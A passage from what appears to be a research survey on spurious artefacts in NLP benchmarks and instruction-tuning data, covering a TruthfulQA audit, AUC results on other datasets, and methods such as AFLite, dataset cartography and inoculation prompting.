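### Auditing finished benchmarks

An even simpler check can expose artefacts in a finished test. TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, now pairs each question with one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to pick the true answer without seeing the question. The classifier used six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether the answer began with one, the amount of hedging, the number of words, their average length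 and how often they repeated. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

The researchers audited 13 other datasets by measuring AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. SNLI scored 0.59 and MultiNLI 0.64, while HaluEval QA, a set of true and made-up answers, scored 0.97. A language model wrote the made-up answers, and they average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the true ones.

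Namjoo and colleagues cleaned TruthfulQA by repeatedly deleting the pair that most reinforced the six clues, then restoring any pair that did no harm. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%. AFLite unsurprisingly left more of these clues in a set of the same size, because it did not target them.

They trained classifiers on the full set of pairs and on the cleaned set, then tested them on new questions whose false answers had the features typical of true ones. Five of the nine language-model classifiers did significantly better on these questions after training on the cleaned set. The accuracy of the one based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing. On new questions with naturally written answers, cleaning made no significant difference for any of the nine. Cleaning may also remove sound examples, since "No" is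 often the right reply to a misconception.

### From single datasets to instruction mixtures

None of these experiments reduced an artefact in a mixture of hundreds of tasks. Most of the methods have results only for classification or multiple-choice datasets, usually with models trained for a single task. The evidence from real instruction mixtures is about finding problems. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked likely errors in P3 and Super-Natural Instructions, and Jiang, Sun and colleagues traced a stock phrase in Tülu 3. UNMASK's search also ran on preference data and found that apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one answer in a pair, but there was no trained model on which to confirm the clue.

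AFLite and product of experts would be difficult to extend to tasks such as writing a summary or a poem, because they compare predictions over a fixed set of labels. Product of experts also needs a biased model for each shortcut, and a developer would have to decide for every task which part of the input to hide. Dataset cartography extends more easily because it needs only the probability that the model assigns to the training answer. The error ranking by Weber-Genzel and colleagues uses much the same information.

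Inoculation prompting is the closest fit for instruction tuning, because developers already wrap converted data in templates and could add a sentence for each known artefact. But Wichers and colleagues trained on one narrow dataset at a time, and early results suggest the protection may weaken with longer training. Their method for choosing a prompt also failed with a base model that did not yet follow instructions, and instruction tuning usually starts from such a model.

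FLAN already includes Adversarial NLI, so instruction-tuned models have been trained on adversarially written data, but its effect on them is unknown. FLAN also caps the number of examples per dataset, which leaves out most of SNLI. A developer could choose the SNLI examples so that "nobody" and "sleeping" occur equally often with each label, without shrinking the training set if SNLI has enough suitable examples. This might have little effect, since correcting wrong training answers barely changed scores on other tasks in the experiment by Weber-Genzel and colleagues.
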